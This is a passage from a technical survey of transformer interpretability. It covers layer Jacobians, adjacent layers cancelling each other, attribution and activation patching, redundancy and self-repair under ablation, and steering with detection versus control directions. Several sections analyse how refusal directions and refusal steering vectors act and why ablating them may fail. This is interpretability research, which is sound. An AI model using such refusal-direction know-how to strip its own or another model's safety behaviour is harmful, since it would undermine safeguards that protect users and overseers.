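N(h) = √d h/‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. (A learned scale for each coordinate follows, which is left out here.) To find its Jacobian, let ĥ = h/‖h‖ be the unit vector along the activation. A small push δ changes the length by about ĥ·δ, so by the quotient rule N changes by

√d (δ/‖h‖ − h(ĥ·δ)/‖h‖²) = (√d/‖h‖)(δ − (ĥ·δ)ĥ)

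The Jacobian is therefore

J_N = (√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

This is a scaled projector that removes the component along the current activation h. If h = (3, 4), a push of (1, 0) changes the normalised vector by about (0.18, −0.14), while a small push along (3, 4) leaves it unchanged.

Let f be the branch without its normalisation, so that F(h) = f(N(h)). The pull-back of y is then y + J_N J_fᵀy. The second term is perpendicular to the current activation h, so a behaviour's sensitivity along h can come only from the skip path. As the norm of h grows, a fixed-size change to h has less effect on the branches, but the skip path still passes it on unchanged.

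Directional ablation often changes the activation a lot, and for large changes normalisation has an effect that the Jacobian does not show. If the ablated direction accounts for 75% of the activation's squared length, removing it halves the length, so after normalisation the branches receive every other feature at twice the size they would have without the ablation. The skip path still carries those features forward at their original size. This is a good reason to be wary of ablating a direction close to the average activation.

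Everett gives one formula that covers the possible positions of the normalisation. The table lists three cases, and in each, J_N is the Jacobian at the vector that the layer normalises.

| Normalisation | Output | Jacobian | Pull-back of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the branch (pre-norm) | h + f(N(h)) | I + J_f J_N | y + J_N J_fᵀy |
| After the branch | h + N(f(h)) | I + J_N J_f | y + J_fᵀJ_N y |
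| After the sum (post-norm) | N(h + f(h)) | J_N(I + J_f) | J_N y + J_fᵀJ_N y |

Gemma 2 normalises both before and after each branch, while OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only after it. In all these designs, the skip path returns y unchanged. The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, in which even the skip part loses its component along the new activation and changes length. Emadi compares pre-norm with post-norm and warns that a separate identity term does not guarantee that a signal gets through, because other terms can cancel it.

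Removing one direction per layer seems to matter little for the stream as a whole. Everett replaced post-norm with a version that has the same output but whose Jacobian rescales without removing a direction. In randomly initialised networks, this changed the effective number of directions that survive to the output by at most 0.4% of the width. That number depended instead on the size of the branch Jacobian relative to the skip path. In a pre-norm network, the stream grows as branches add to it, so the relative size of the branches falls roughly as one over the square root of depth, whereas in post-norm it stays constant. In GPT-2, the measured ratio fell with depth both before and after training. A fixed vector should therefore keep its meaning better in the later layers of a pre-norm model.

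### Jacobians of trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) tested something close to this in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They averaged the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For each layer, they measured the overlap between the 64 input directions that the average Jacobian stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same subspace. Unrelated sets would overlap by about 0.02.

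| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

The late layers mostly leave their strongest directions unchanged, so using the same vector before and after such a layer is a fair approximation. It is a poor approximation in the early layers of Llama and Gemma, at least for the directions those layers amplify.

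The skip path accounts for most of the agreement in late layers. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from the Jacobian, leaving only J_F, the overlap in Llama stayed below about 0.2 at every depth. The ratio of J_F's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to the full Jacobian's norm fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. If the skip and branch terms were uncorrelated, the skip path's share of the squared norm would rise from 7% to 73%.

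Leakage requires uneven stretching, and the layers stretch the stream very unevenly. In Llama, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is around a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers, and between 100,000 and a million towards the end. Because these ratios depend on only the two most extreme directions, they show that leakage could be large, but not how large it is for a given concept.

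In untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues of the same matrices cluster tightly around 1 after the first layer, as expected if the skip path dominates, and training spreads them out. In Llama's middle layers, between 17% and 30% have a magnitude above 1, which indicates expansion. About 98% of the eigenvalues in all the models come in complex pairs, each of which describes a plane that the layer rotates as well as stretches. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations. The 98% figure is weak evidence for this, because nearly 99% of the eigenvalues of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are also complex, with only about 51 real ones on average.

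Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small change to the residual stream carries through the whole network. The researchers summarise the product by its effective rank, the number of equally strong directions that would be as spread out as the actual singular values. In Llama, the effective rank fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all 32 layers. Across all layers, it was 5.9 in Gemma, and in OLMo it was 326 before training and about 42 after. Directions outside the strongest few still have some effect.

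This affects how we should compare gradients. If J is the Jacobian from an early layer to the last one, with singular values σ_i, input directions v_i and output directions u_i, the pull-back of y is

Jᵀy = Σ σ_i (u_i·y) v_i

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) use this formula to express token directions in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. When a few σ_i are far larger than the rest, almost any y pulls back to a mixture of the same few v_i. If there were seven equally strong directions, the cosine between the gradients of two unrelated behaviours would have a standard deviation of 1/√7, or 0.38, compared with 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.4 between two gradients at the first layer would then not be evidence of a shared mechanism.

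Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's activation through each layer without the other tokens, which limits their measurements in two ways. The token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention-weight pathway disappears. It also receives no information from other positions. The measurements therefore miss much of what happens in the attention branch, which matters most for context.

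The other limitation is that opposite effects cancel when averaged, as they do in the Jacobian lens. One layer Jacobian might rotate a plane by 90 degrees and another by −90 degrees. Each preserves all lengths, but their average is the zero matrix. Ostrow and colleagues examined the Jacobians from the middle to the last layer of four open models and showed that the singular values of the average can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices. They express the length of the average response to a push as the product of the average length of the responses, their consistency across later token positions and their consistency across contexts.

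Different layers also seem to act on related directions. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jacobians of blocks without the skip path and found that the leading singular vectors of different blocks tended to line up, more so in models with better benchmark scores. Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the strongest outputs of one layer match the strongest inputs of the next, and found an overlap close to chance in most cases. Both results can be true if neighbouring layers read from similar directions and write to similar directions, but the directions they write to differ from those they read from.

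### Layers that cancel the previous layer

The branches can also cancel what the skip path carries. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers' contributions pointed in partly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. For contributions paired from different tokens, the mean was −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.033, so chance does not explain the result. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

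The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of each network and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Everett's measurements on GPT-2 are consistent with this. The Jacobians of its trained MLP blocks were weakly similar (average cosine of 0.15 to 0.18), so they tended to reinforce each other. Training produces the cancellation where it exists. OLMo 7B showed none after 5% of its training, and the first signs had appeared by 21%.

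To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's contribution just before it entered the next layer. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and the response was close to linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something in the missing direction, especially early in the network. MLPs appear to do most of the cancelling, but attention does some of it.

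Patrawala and colleagues conclude that normalisation can't be the whole cause of the cancellation. It could contribute because the length of the stream hardly affects what a branch computes, so a branch might write too much and the next layer might correct the excess. But the cancellation is stronger in Gemma 2 than in the original Gemma, although Gemma 2's extra normalisation after each branch should make the stream's length more predictable. The cancellation also persists in OLMo 2.

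The Jacobian shows which directions a layer cancels. For a push δ, the branches reinforce it if δ·J_Fδ is positive and oppose it if this is negative. Only the symmetric part of the Jacobian,

S = (J_F + J_Fᵀ)/2

affects the result, because δ·J_Fδ and δ·J_Fᵀδ are equal. A unit push along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ leaves the layer with a component of 1 + λ along that eigenvector, where the 1 comes from the skip path. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative.

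The researchers then took 50 cases where the next layer opposed the previous one and looked at the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer had written most. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancelled some components almost completely and increased others by about half. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. The 50 directions accounted for only slightly more than 15% of the variance of what the previous layer had written.

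Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several features and the next rejects those that do not fit the context. After the digits "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the right one. They have not tested this explanation, and the eigenvalues alone do not support it over a simpler one, which is that the next layer moves information to a different direction. Take

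J_F = [[−1, −1], [1, −1]]

I + J_F is [[0, −1], [1, 0]], a 90-degree rotation that loses no information, although the eigenvalues of S, both −1, seem to indicate complete cancellation. The measured branch Jacobians are far from symmetric, so we need to rule out that they also rotate the feature rather than remove it. One could train a new probe after the second layer and test whether it still recovers the supposedly rejected feature.

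Under either explanation, if a direction is found just after one layer, the residual stream may have no component along it after the next layer. Projecting the direction out would then remove something between the two layers but almost nothing one layer later. Steering could fail for the same reason. Patrawala and colleagues think that cancellation may be why effective steering sometimes requires setting a feature to ten times its largest natural value, and they propose steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

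The problem may be worse at the positions where researchers usually look for refusal directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 12 of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers opposed each other on newline characters and on the word "assistant", which are part of the template before a reply. On the word "sustainability", fewer than 8 pairs did. Before assuming that the choice of layer matters little, it would be worth passing a direction taken from a template token through the next layer or two to check how much of it remains.

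## Which components write a behaviour direction, and which read it?

Each component adds its output to the residual stream. A component writes a behaviour direction v if its output extends along v, and a later component reads v if its output changes when the stream moves along v. A component can write strongly along a direction that no later component reads, so finding the writers is not enough to explain a behaviour.

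### Direct attribution

Let e be the embedding and c₁, …, c_n the vectors that attention heads and MLPs have added to the stream by some layer. The stream is h = e + c₁ + … + c_n, so

v·h = v·e + v·c₁ + … + v·c_n

and each component's contribution along v is a dot product. This calculation is called direct attribution, or direct logit attribution when v is the unembedding vector of a token. It also works for single neurons. Neuron j of an MLP adds a fixed vector w_j multiplied by the neuron's activation a_j, so it contributes a_j(v·w_j).

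Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, used direct attribution to make five reasoning models less sensitive to irrelevant information in maths problems. For each model, they took up to 20 problems that it solved only when the irrelevant information was absent, and computed two directions from the differences in activations. They then found the heads and neurons that wrote along these directions and edited their output weights to prevent this. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on problems with irrelevant information and by 2 points on the original problems. The edit covered a quarter of the neurons with positive contributions but every head with a positive contribution, so the result provides little evidence about whether the heads that write most matter most.

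### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Direct attribution does not show what later layers do with a component's output. In a made-up model with a three-dimensional stream, head A writes (4, 0, 0) and head B writes (0, 1, 0) on harmful requests. A later MLP writes three times the value of coordinate 2 into coordinate 3, which is the refusal logit. On harmless requests, none of the three writes anything. Just before the MLP, the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests is (4, 1, 0), or v = (0.97, 0.24, 0) at unit length.

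| Component | Output | Contribution along v | Direct contribution to refusal logit | Fall in refusal logit when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 0, 0) | 3.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | (0, 1, 0) | 0.24 | 0 | 3 |
| MLP | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Head A writes 94% of the behaviour direction, but nothing reads its output. Direct logit attribution credits only the MLP, although the MLP would write nothing without head B.

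The last column shows the result of activation patching. This method runs the model on two inputs, replaces one component's output in the first run with its output from the second, and lets the later layers recompute. The falls add up to 6, although the logit is only 3, because head B and the MLP are two steps on the same path. To identify readers, one can patch a single connection, which changes only what one later component receives from one earlier component.

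Patching every component separately takes a forward pass for each, while attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. If g is the gradient of the behaviour score with respect to a component's output, replacing the output c with c′ changes the score by about g·(c′ − c). The example is linear, so the estimate is exact. If the MLP instead wrote 3 whenever coordinate 2 exceeded 0.5, the gradient would be zero and attribution patching would miss head B's effect. Integrated gradients, computed along a path between the two runs, reduce this problem.

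Activation patching can also miss a component that has a backup. Suppose the MLP has this threshold and a third head also writes (0, 1, 0). Replacing either head's output leaves coordinate 2 at 1, so neither head seems to matter, but replacing both outputs stops the refusal.

### What a head reads and what it copies

An attention head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x from the normalised stream x at each token position. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

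α_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j)/√d_h

where d_h is the length of the query. The head then writes Σ_j α_ij W_O W_V x_j at position i. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head gets its information. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what it writes. These correspond to the attention-weight pathway and the value pathway.

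Now add the same steering vector s at every position, and ignore normalisation. The attention weights sum to 1, so the direct effect on the head's output is W_O W_V s, whatever the attention pattern. The query–key product becomes

(W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)·(W_K s) + (W_Q s)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q s)·(W_K s)

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. Only the third can change where the head attends. A vector added at every position should therefore have less influence through QK than one added at a few positions.

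### How refusal vectors take effect

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal vectors act in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text. Wherever the two runs favoured different next tokens, they scored the behaviour as the difference between those tokens' logits. They then ranked the connections between components from the steering layer onwards, using attribution patching with gradients averaged over ten steering strengths.

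They then steered the models but held all except the highest-ranked connections at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen) recovered 85% of steering's effect on the score, while the remaining connections alone recovered almost none.

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors at the same layer, one to make desired responses more likely and the other to raise their likelihood relative to undesired ones. The cosines between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but when circuits for two different vectors were compared, at least about 90% of the connections in the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of another vector's effect, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

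This supports the view that many directions control refusal through one largely shared mechanism. However, the vectors were not fully independent, because some of the responses used to train the new vectors came from the model steered with the difference-in-means vector. The study also tested only one layer per model, so vectors added at other layers might act through other components.

Cheng and colleagues compared the routes by blocking the difference-in-means vector's influence on one kind of computation at a time. The table shows the percentage of the steering effect lost in each case, averaged over harmful and harmless requests.

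| Influence blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effects on attention weights (QK) | 4.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| All effects on values (OV) | 65.5 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Direct effect on values only | 47.5 | 62.0 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Direct effect on MLP inputs only | 26.0 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.2 |

Freezing every attention pattern weakened steering by only 8.83% on average, so these vectors act mainly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute. This may be partly because the researchers added the vector at every position, which leads to the cancellation in the softmax. Attention patterns can matter for other kinds of steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), for example, examines vectors added directly to the queries, which act by redirecting attention.

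The 64% figure includes effects that reach the values through earlier components, while the MLP figure covers only the direct effect, so comparing them does not show that attention matters more than the MLPs. The comparable figures are 47% and 45.2%, and about half of the most important connections led into MLPs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the MLPs closely.

The OV calculation also helps interpret a steering vector. In Gemma, the logit lens gave meaningless fragments for one of the trained vectors. When the researchers first multiplied that vector by the OV matrices of a head in layer 16, the logit lens gave words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". A different head, in layer 17, seemed to write the opposite of harm-related words, partly counteracting the steering. The researchers chose these words by hand from the top 20, so the examples are only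 illustrative.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues set most coordinates of the vectors to zero, keeping those where the average gradient was large. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of the coordinates removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Even a random Gaussian vector roughly keeps its direction when most of its coordinates are removed. Its largest 20% hold about 65% of its squared length, so keeping only those gives a vector with a cosine of 0.81 to the original. Dropping the smallest coordinates also worked until about 80% were gone. Using gradients to choose the coordinates helped beyond that point, but the result does not show that refusal occupies a few special coordinates.

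### Attention and MLP writes along concept directions

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, studied a much wider range of concepts. They defined 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and had two language models write about 2 million short stories in five languages and ten genres. Each pair of stories started from the same setup but illustrated opposite concepts. They used the difference in means to compute a vector for each concept pair in six models: the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

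Estimating a consistent direction took more data than separating new stories. With 8 stories on each side, vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors computed from different stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

To explain why steering works best in the middle layers, the researchers used direct attribution on 259 concept pairs. Each concept vector is a difference between two averages of the stream, so it is also the sum of the corresponding differences in attention outputs, MLP outputs and embeddings. They measured how much each layer's MLP contributed along the concept vector at the end of the network. The typical contribution was negative in the early middle layers and turned positive at layer 19 of 36 in Qwen, 15 of 32 in Llama and 23 of 42 in Gemma.

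They reasoned that a steering vector added too early shrinks before it reaches the layers that strengthen the concept, while one added too late misses some of those layers. Let m_b be the MLP's contribution at layer b, and let g_b be that contribution divided by what attention and the MLPs have already written along the final vector. The predicted effect of steering at layer r is

E(r) = Σ_{b ≥ r} max(m_b, 0) × Π_{r ≤ b′ < b} (1 + g_{b′})

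Suppose four layers have g = −0.2, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the last two make positive contributions, of 0.3 each. The prediction for steering at the third layer is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. The predictions for the first, second and fourth layers are 0.48, 0.60 and 0.30, so the prediction peaks at the third layer, where the contributions become positive.

The formula uses only activations from the stories, with no steering. It predicted that the concept would appear most strongly in the output after steering at layer 19 in Qwen, 15 in Llama and 23 in Gemma. According to an AI judge, the best layers were 19, 14 and 22.

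Coming within one layer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tested only 11 to 15 middle layers per model. Always choosing the halfway point would have missed by one layer in Qwen and Gemma and two in Llama. The match across all tested layers is better evidence, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the predictions and the judge's scores. Simplified versions of the formula failed in at least one model. The judge scored how strongly the text expressed the concept, regardless of fluency.

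The evidence suggests that a negative MLP contribution does not mean the MLPs specifically suppress the concept. In Qwen, Scherbakov and colleagues found that middle-layer MLPs weakened the representation of the situation shared by both stories about as much as that of the contrast between them. They also pushed the stream along about 1,000 directions per layer and measured the MLPs' responses. At layer 10, the MLP offset 19% of a push along a typical concept vector and 34% of a push along a random direction. The opposition was weaker along directions in which activations normally vary more. A concept vector may therefore survive the middle layers better than a random one simply because it lies along such directions.

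### Responses to attention and MLP outputs

Attribution patching is exact only if the later layers respond linearly. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well several attribution methods predict a component's full effect in SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They measured that effect by removing the component's output at one token position, running the remaining layers, and recording the change in the predicted token's logit relative to the average logit.

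The lexical reference frame method passes the activation through the model's actual remaining layers but limits how often information can move between positions. In the version with one round of attention, the current token attends to earlier tokens, but an average-based estimate replaces the earlier tokens' attention to one another. The method calculates a component's effect as the difference between the output with and without that component's write.

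The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the measured effects, averaged over layers.

| Method | Attention, SmolLM3 | Attention, OLMo3 | MLP, SmolLM3 | MLP, OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Attribution patching | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Reference frame, one round | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Direct logit attribution did poorly because most of a component's effect passes through later layers. Attribution patching did nearly as well on attention as the reference frame, but much worse on MLPs. Gu and colleagues conclude that later layers respond almost linearly to what attention writes, but very nonlinearly to what MLPs write.

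"Almost linearly" seems too strong. Attribution patching used the model's exact gradient, so a perfectly linear response would have given a correlation of 1 rather than 0.75 or 0.84. The difference between attention and MLPs could also come from the size of their writes, since a larger change makes the higher-order terms matter more. Comparing attention and MLP writes of the same size would test this.

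A gradient-based ranking is less reliable for MLPs than for attention. This matters for refusal, where MLPs receive many of the important connections. A sensible approach is to use gradients to select candidates, then patch the top-ranked MLPs directly.

The results also show that a token's sensitivity direction varies a lot with context. Halfway through the network, no fixed direction for a token can have an average cosine above about 0.30 in SmolLM3 or 0.35 in OLMo3 with the gradients of its logit in different contexts. This limit, which also applies to the Jacobian lens, follows from the gradients' low average pairwise cosine, κ, of about 0.09 to 0.12. The mean of unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of κ has a length of about √κ, which is also the highest average cosine that any fixed direction can have with them. These figures are for single tokens, and a behaviour such as refusal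 might have more consistent gradients.

### Replacing an output and deleting it

The result of patching also depends on what replaces the original output. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, introduced a variance-based method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, that compares two choices. One replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, and the other replaces it with zeros. If Y is the normal behaviour score and Y′ the score after the change, the sensitivity is

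E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y))

The sensitivity is 0 if the change has no effect, and 1 if Y′ is as unrelated to Y as the score on a random other prompt. Subtracting the sensitivity to zeros from the sensitivity to swaps shows whether wrong information disrupts the score more than no information does.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers tested recall of facts using 500 pairs of prompts, chosen to have similar scores and similar amounts of direct attribution at each layer. In one test, they replaced the first MLP's output at the last token of "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. Across all the pairs, this MLP ranked first of the 24 attention and MLP blocks in sensitivity to swapped outputs. It ranked 9th when they replaced outputs with zeros, 11th by direct logit attribution and 13th by a refined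 form of attribution patching. Swapping its output had 2.31 times the effect of deleting it.

Most of the effect came through later layers. When Guo and colleagues made the swap but held the late attention and MLP outputs at their normal values, 82% of the squared change in the score disappeared. Direct attribution to the first MLP would miss this indirect effect.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the first MLP carries information about the relation, such as ownership or location. Its sensitivity was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation. A simpler explanation is that the MLP mainly encodes the current token. The last word of these prompts, such as "by" or "in", often depends on the relation. Comparing prompts that express the same relation but end in different words would help distinguish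 these explanations.

The same block can matter for one task and not for another. When the task was to identify a person mentioned earlier in the sentence, attention in a late layer was most sensitive to swaps, and deleting the first MLP's output did more harm than swapping it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most sensitive block for factual recall was the first attention layer rather than an MLP. The tests covered only single-token answers, so they do not show which components carry information about refusal or toxicity.

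### Redundancy across layers

Removing a direction at one layer may have little effect because later layers also write it. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to the component along v. If we remove the component after layer 5, the last five layers still add 5, even if their outputs don't change in response to the removal. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects a behaviour direction out at all 80 layers of a model.

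Experiments on concepts other than refusal show similar redundancy. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) identifies regions of the network where a concept's direction forms and then settles. Removing the concept in the deepest such region was the most effective single intervention in 40 of 42 cases, but it never came close to suppressing the concept completely. The direction also rotated within these regions, with an average cosine of 0.285 between the direction at the start of a region and at its end. Ablating a vector taken from one layer may therefore fail to remove what another layer writes.

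Later layers can also reconstruct a direction from other information. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests this in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. Removing a single concept's direction in the second loop left all 42 test answers unchanged, because the next loop restored the direction, but removing the ten directions that best reconstructed the activation left only 6 unchanged. Those ten directions probably also contained other information needed for the answer, so this result does not show that the concept occupies ten dimensions.

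Redundancy within a single layer is a separate problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives the example of an activation (y, y). Zeroing the first coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y, but the model fails if its later layers read only the first coordinate. If they read only the second, the change has no effect. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because a test of that would have to remove every copy.

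Later components may also change what they write in response to the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that ablating one attention layer often led another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual heads on ordinary text, although the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair happens without a backup component switching on. Suppose one component adds 10 to a logit and a later one subtracts 40% of whatever the first writes, leaving the logit at 6. Deleting the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 6 rather than 10. The second component follows the same rule throughout, even though it appears to make up for the missing 4. Ablation correctly measures the first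 component's total effect (6) but understates its direct contribution (10).

Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' activations between their normal values for true and false statements, and measured the contributions of later neurons and other weight-based directions. Of the 81 contributions, 68 followed a sloping straight line, without the jump expected from a component that switches on as a backup, and 52 of those 68 opposed the original neurons. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two others fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

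The more closely an original neuron's output vector aligned with a later component's input weights, the steeper the later component's line tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Searching for readers by comparing these weights takes little compute, but it ignores indirect routes and does not predict whether a component will support or oppose the signal. The researchers had selected components whose output vectors matched words for truth or falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may not be typical.

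The same test could show why a behaviour direction returns after it is removed. One could remove different fractions of the direction at one layer and measure how much each later component writes along it. If the later writes stay constant, the components would have added the direction anyway. If the writes grow steadily as more is removed, the components normally oppose the direction. A sudden jump in the writes would indicate a backup.

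## Does a direction that detects a behaviour also control it?

A direction can separate activations well even if later layers hardly use it, so a direction that detects a behaviour well may control it poorly. Yang and colleagues' toxicity probes could also reduce toxicity, but Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment were not the best for steering them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared a behaviour that a single direction both detects and controls with one that a direction can detect without controlling. Most of its experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

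### Output format and invented facts

When asked for JSON, Gemma always put its answer inside a code fence. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the fence's unembedding vector from that of the opening brace "{" and scaled the result to length one. The component of an activation along this direction showed whether the answer would be fenced. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 of 26, with a strength of 3.5, removed the fence from every answer, and all the answers were still valid and correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length affected the fence, nor did any of ten directions built from unrelated token pairs.

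To study invented facts, the researchers asked the model about 50 things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 that do. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The invented names looked made up, so the probe may have responded partly to unfamiliar spellings. However, a single attention head also distinguished obscure real things from well-known ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

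The difference in means also detected invented names perfectly, but adding it made Gemma refuse less and invent more. The researchers built a second detector by averaging the unembedding vectors of cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracting the average for confident ones, such as "Paris". Adding this vector reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, and Gemma still answered all the real questions. They built the control direction the same way, using words that begin refusals, such as "cannot", and words that begin ordinary answers, such as "Yes", but it had an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector.

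The control direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the word-based detector and −0.06 with the difference in means. These two detectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare the control direction with, as was also the case for Llorente-Saguer's harmful-intent directions.

### What the cosine measures

The cosine between the word-based detector and the control direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Chance would give about 0.02. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after. Galeone and colleagues interpret these results as a weak but real alignment that the model acquires in pretraining.

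A simpler explanation is that the hand-picked word lists overlap. The detector adds "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", and subtracts "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The control direction adds "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracts "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Each word has a weight of ±0.2 in the detector and ±0.25 in the control direction. If all the unembedding vectors were perpendicular and had length 1, "I" and "The" would each contribute 0.05 to the dot product and "It" would contribute −0.05, for a total of 0.05. The directions would have lengths of √0.4 and √0.5, so their cosine would be 0.11. Real unembedding vectors are not perpendicular, but the shared words could account for most of the 0.12. The researchers used the same lists for every model, which could also explain why the result varied so little.

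Galeone and colleagues find that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. For output format, the difference in means was nearly perpendicular to the control direction, as it was for invented facts, yet format was easy to control. Format differed in that its control direction also worked as a detector, which one can only find out by testing it. The cosine also does not predict what a model does without steering. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented thing, while Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of 0.13 and invented answers.

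The researchers then tried to combine detection and control by rotating the detector d towards the control direction:

d(θ) = cos θ d + sin θ c

where c is the part of the control direction perpendicular to d, scaled to length one. At 15 degrees, the cosine with the control direction rises from 0.12 to 0.37. With this vector added, Gemma 2 2B refused 73% of 30 questions about obviously invented names, up from 40%, and 60% of 30 questions with more plausible inventions, such as a fictional treaty, up from 13%. It wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

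This shows that the rotated vector can steer, but not that rotating it helped, because the researchers compared it only with no steering. They had chosen the angle in a test on 20 easier inventions. Gemma refused 12 of these without steering, 17 with the unrotated detector, 18 with the detector rotated by 15 degrees and 16 with it rotated by 90 degrees, so rotation added at most one refusal.

### Different vectors with the same effect

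Even when a direction controls a behaviour, other directions may have the same effect. Adding a vector v with strength α changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, it lies in the null space of J, and

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect to first order. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* concludes that a model's behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector.

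Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, x and y, and the behaviour score is 3x + 4y. Adding v = (1, 0) raises the score by 3. Adding n = (4, −3) leaves it unchanged, so adding v − n = (−3, 3) also raises it by 3, although v − n has a cosine of −0.71 with v. Something similar may explain why Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors acted through largely the same connections despite their low cosines with each other.

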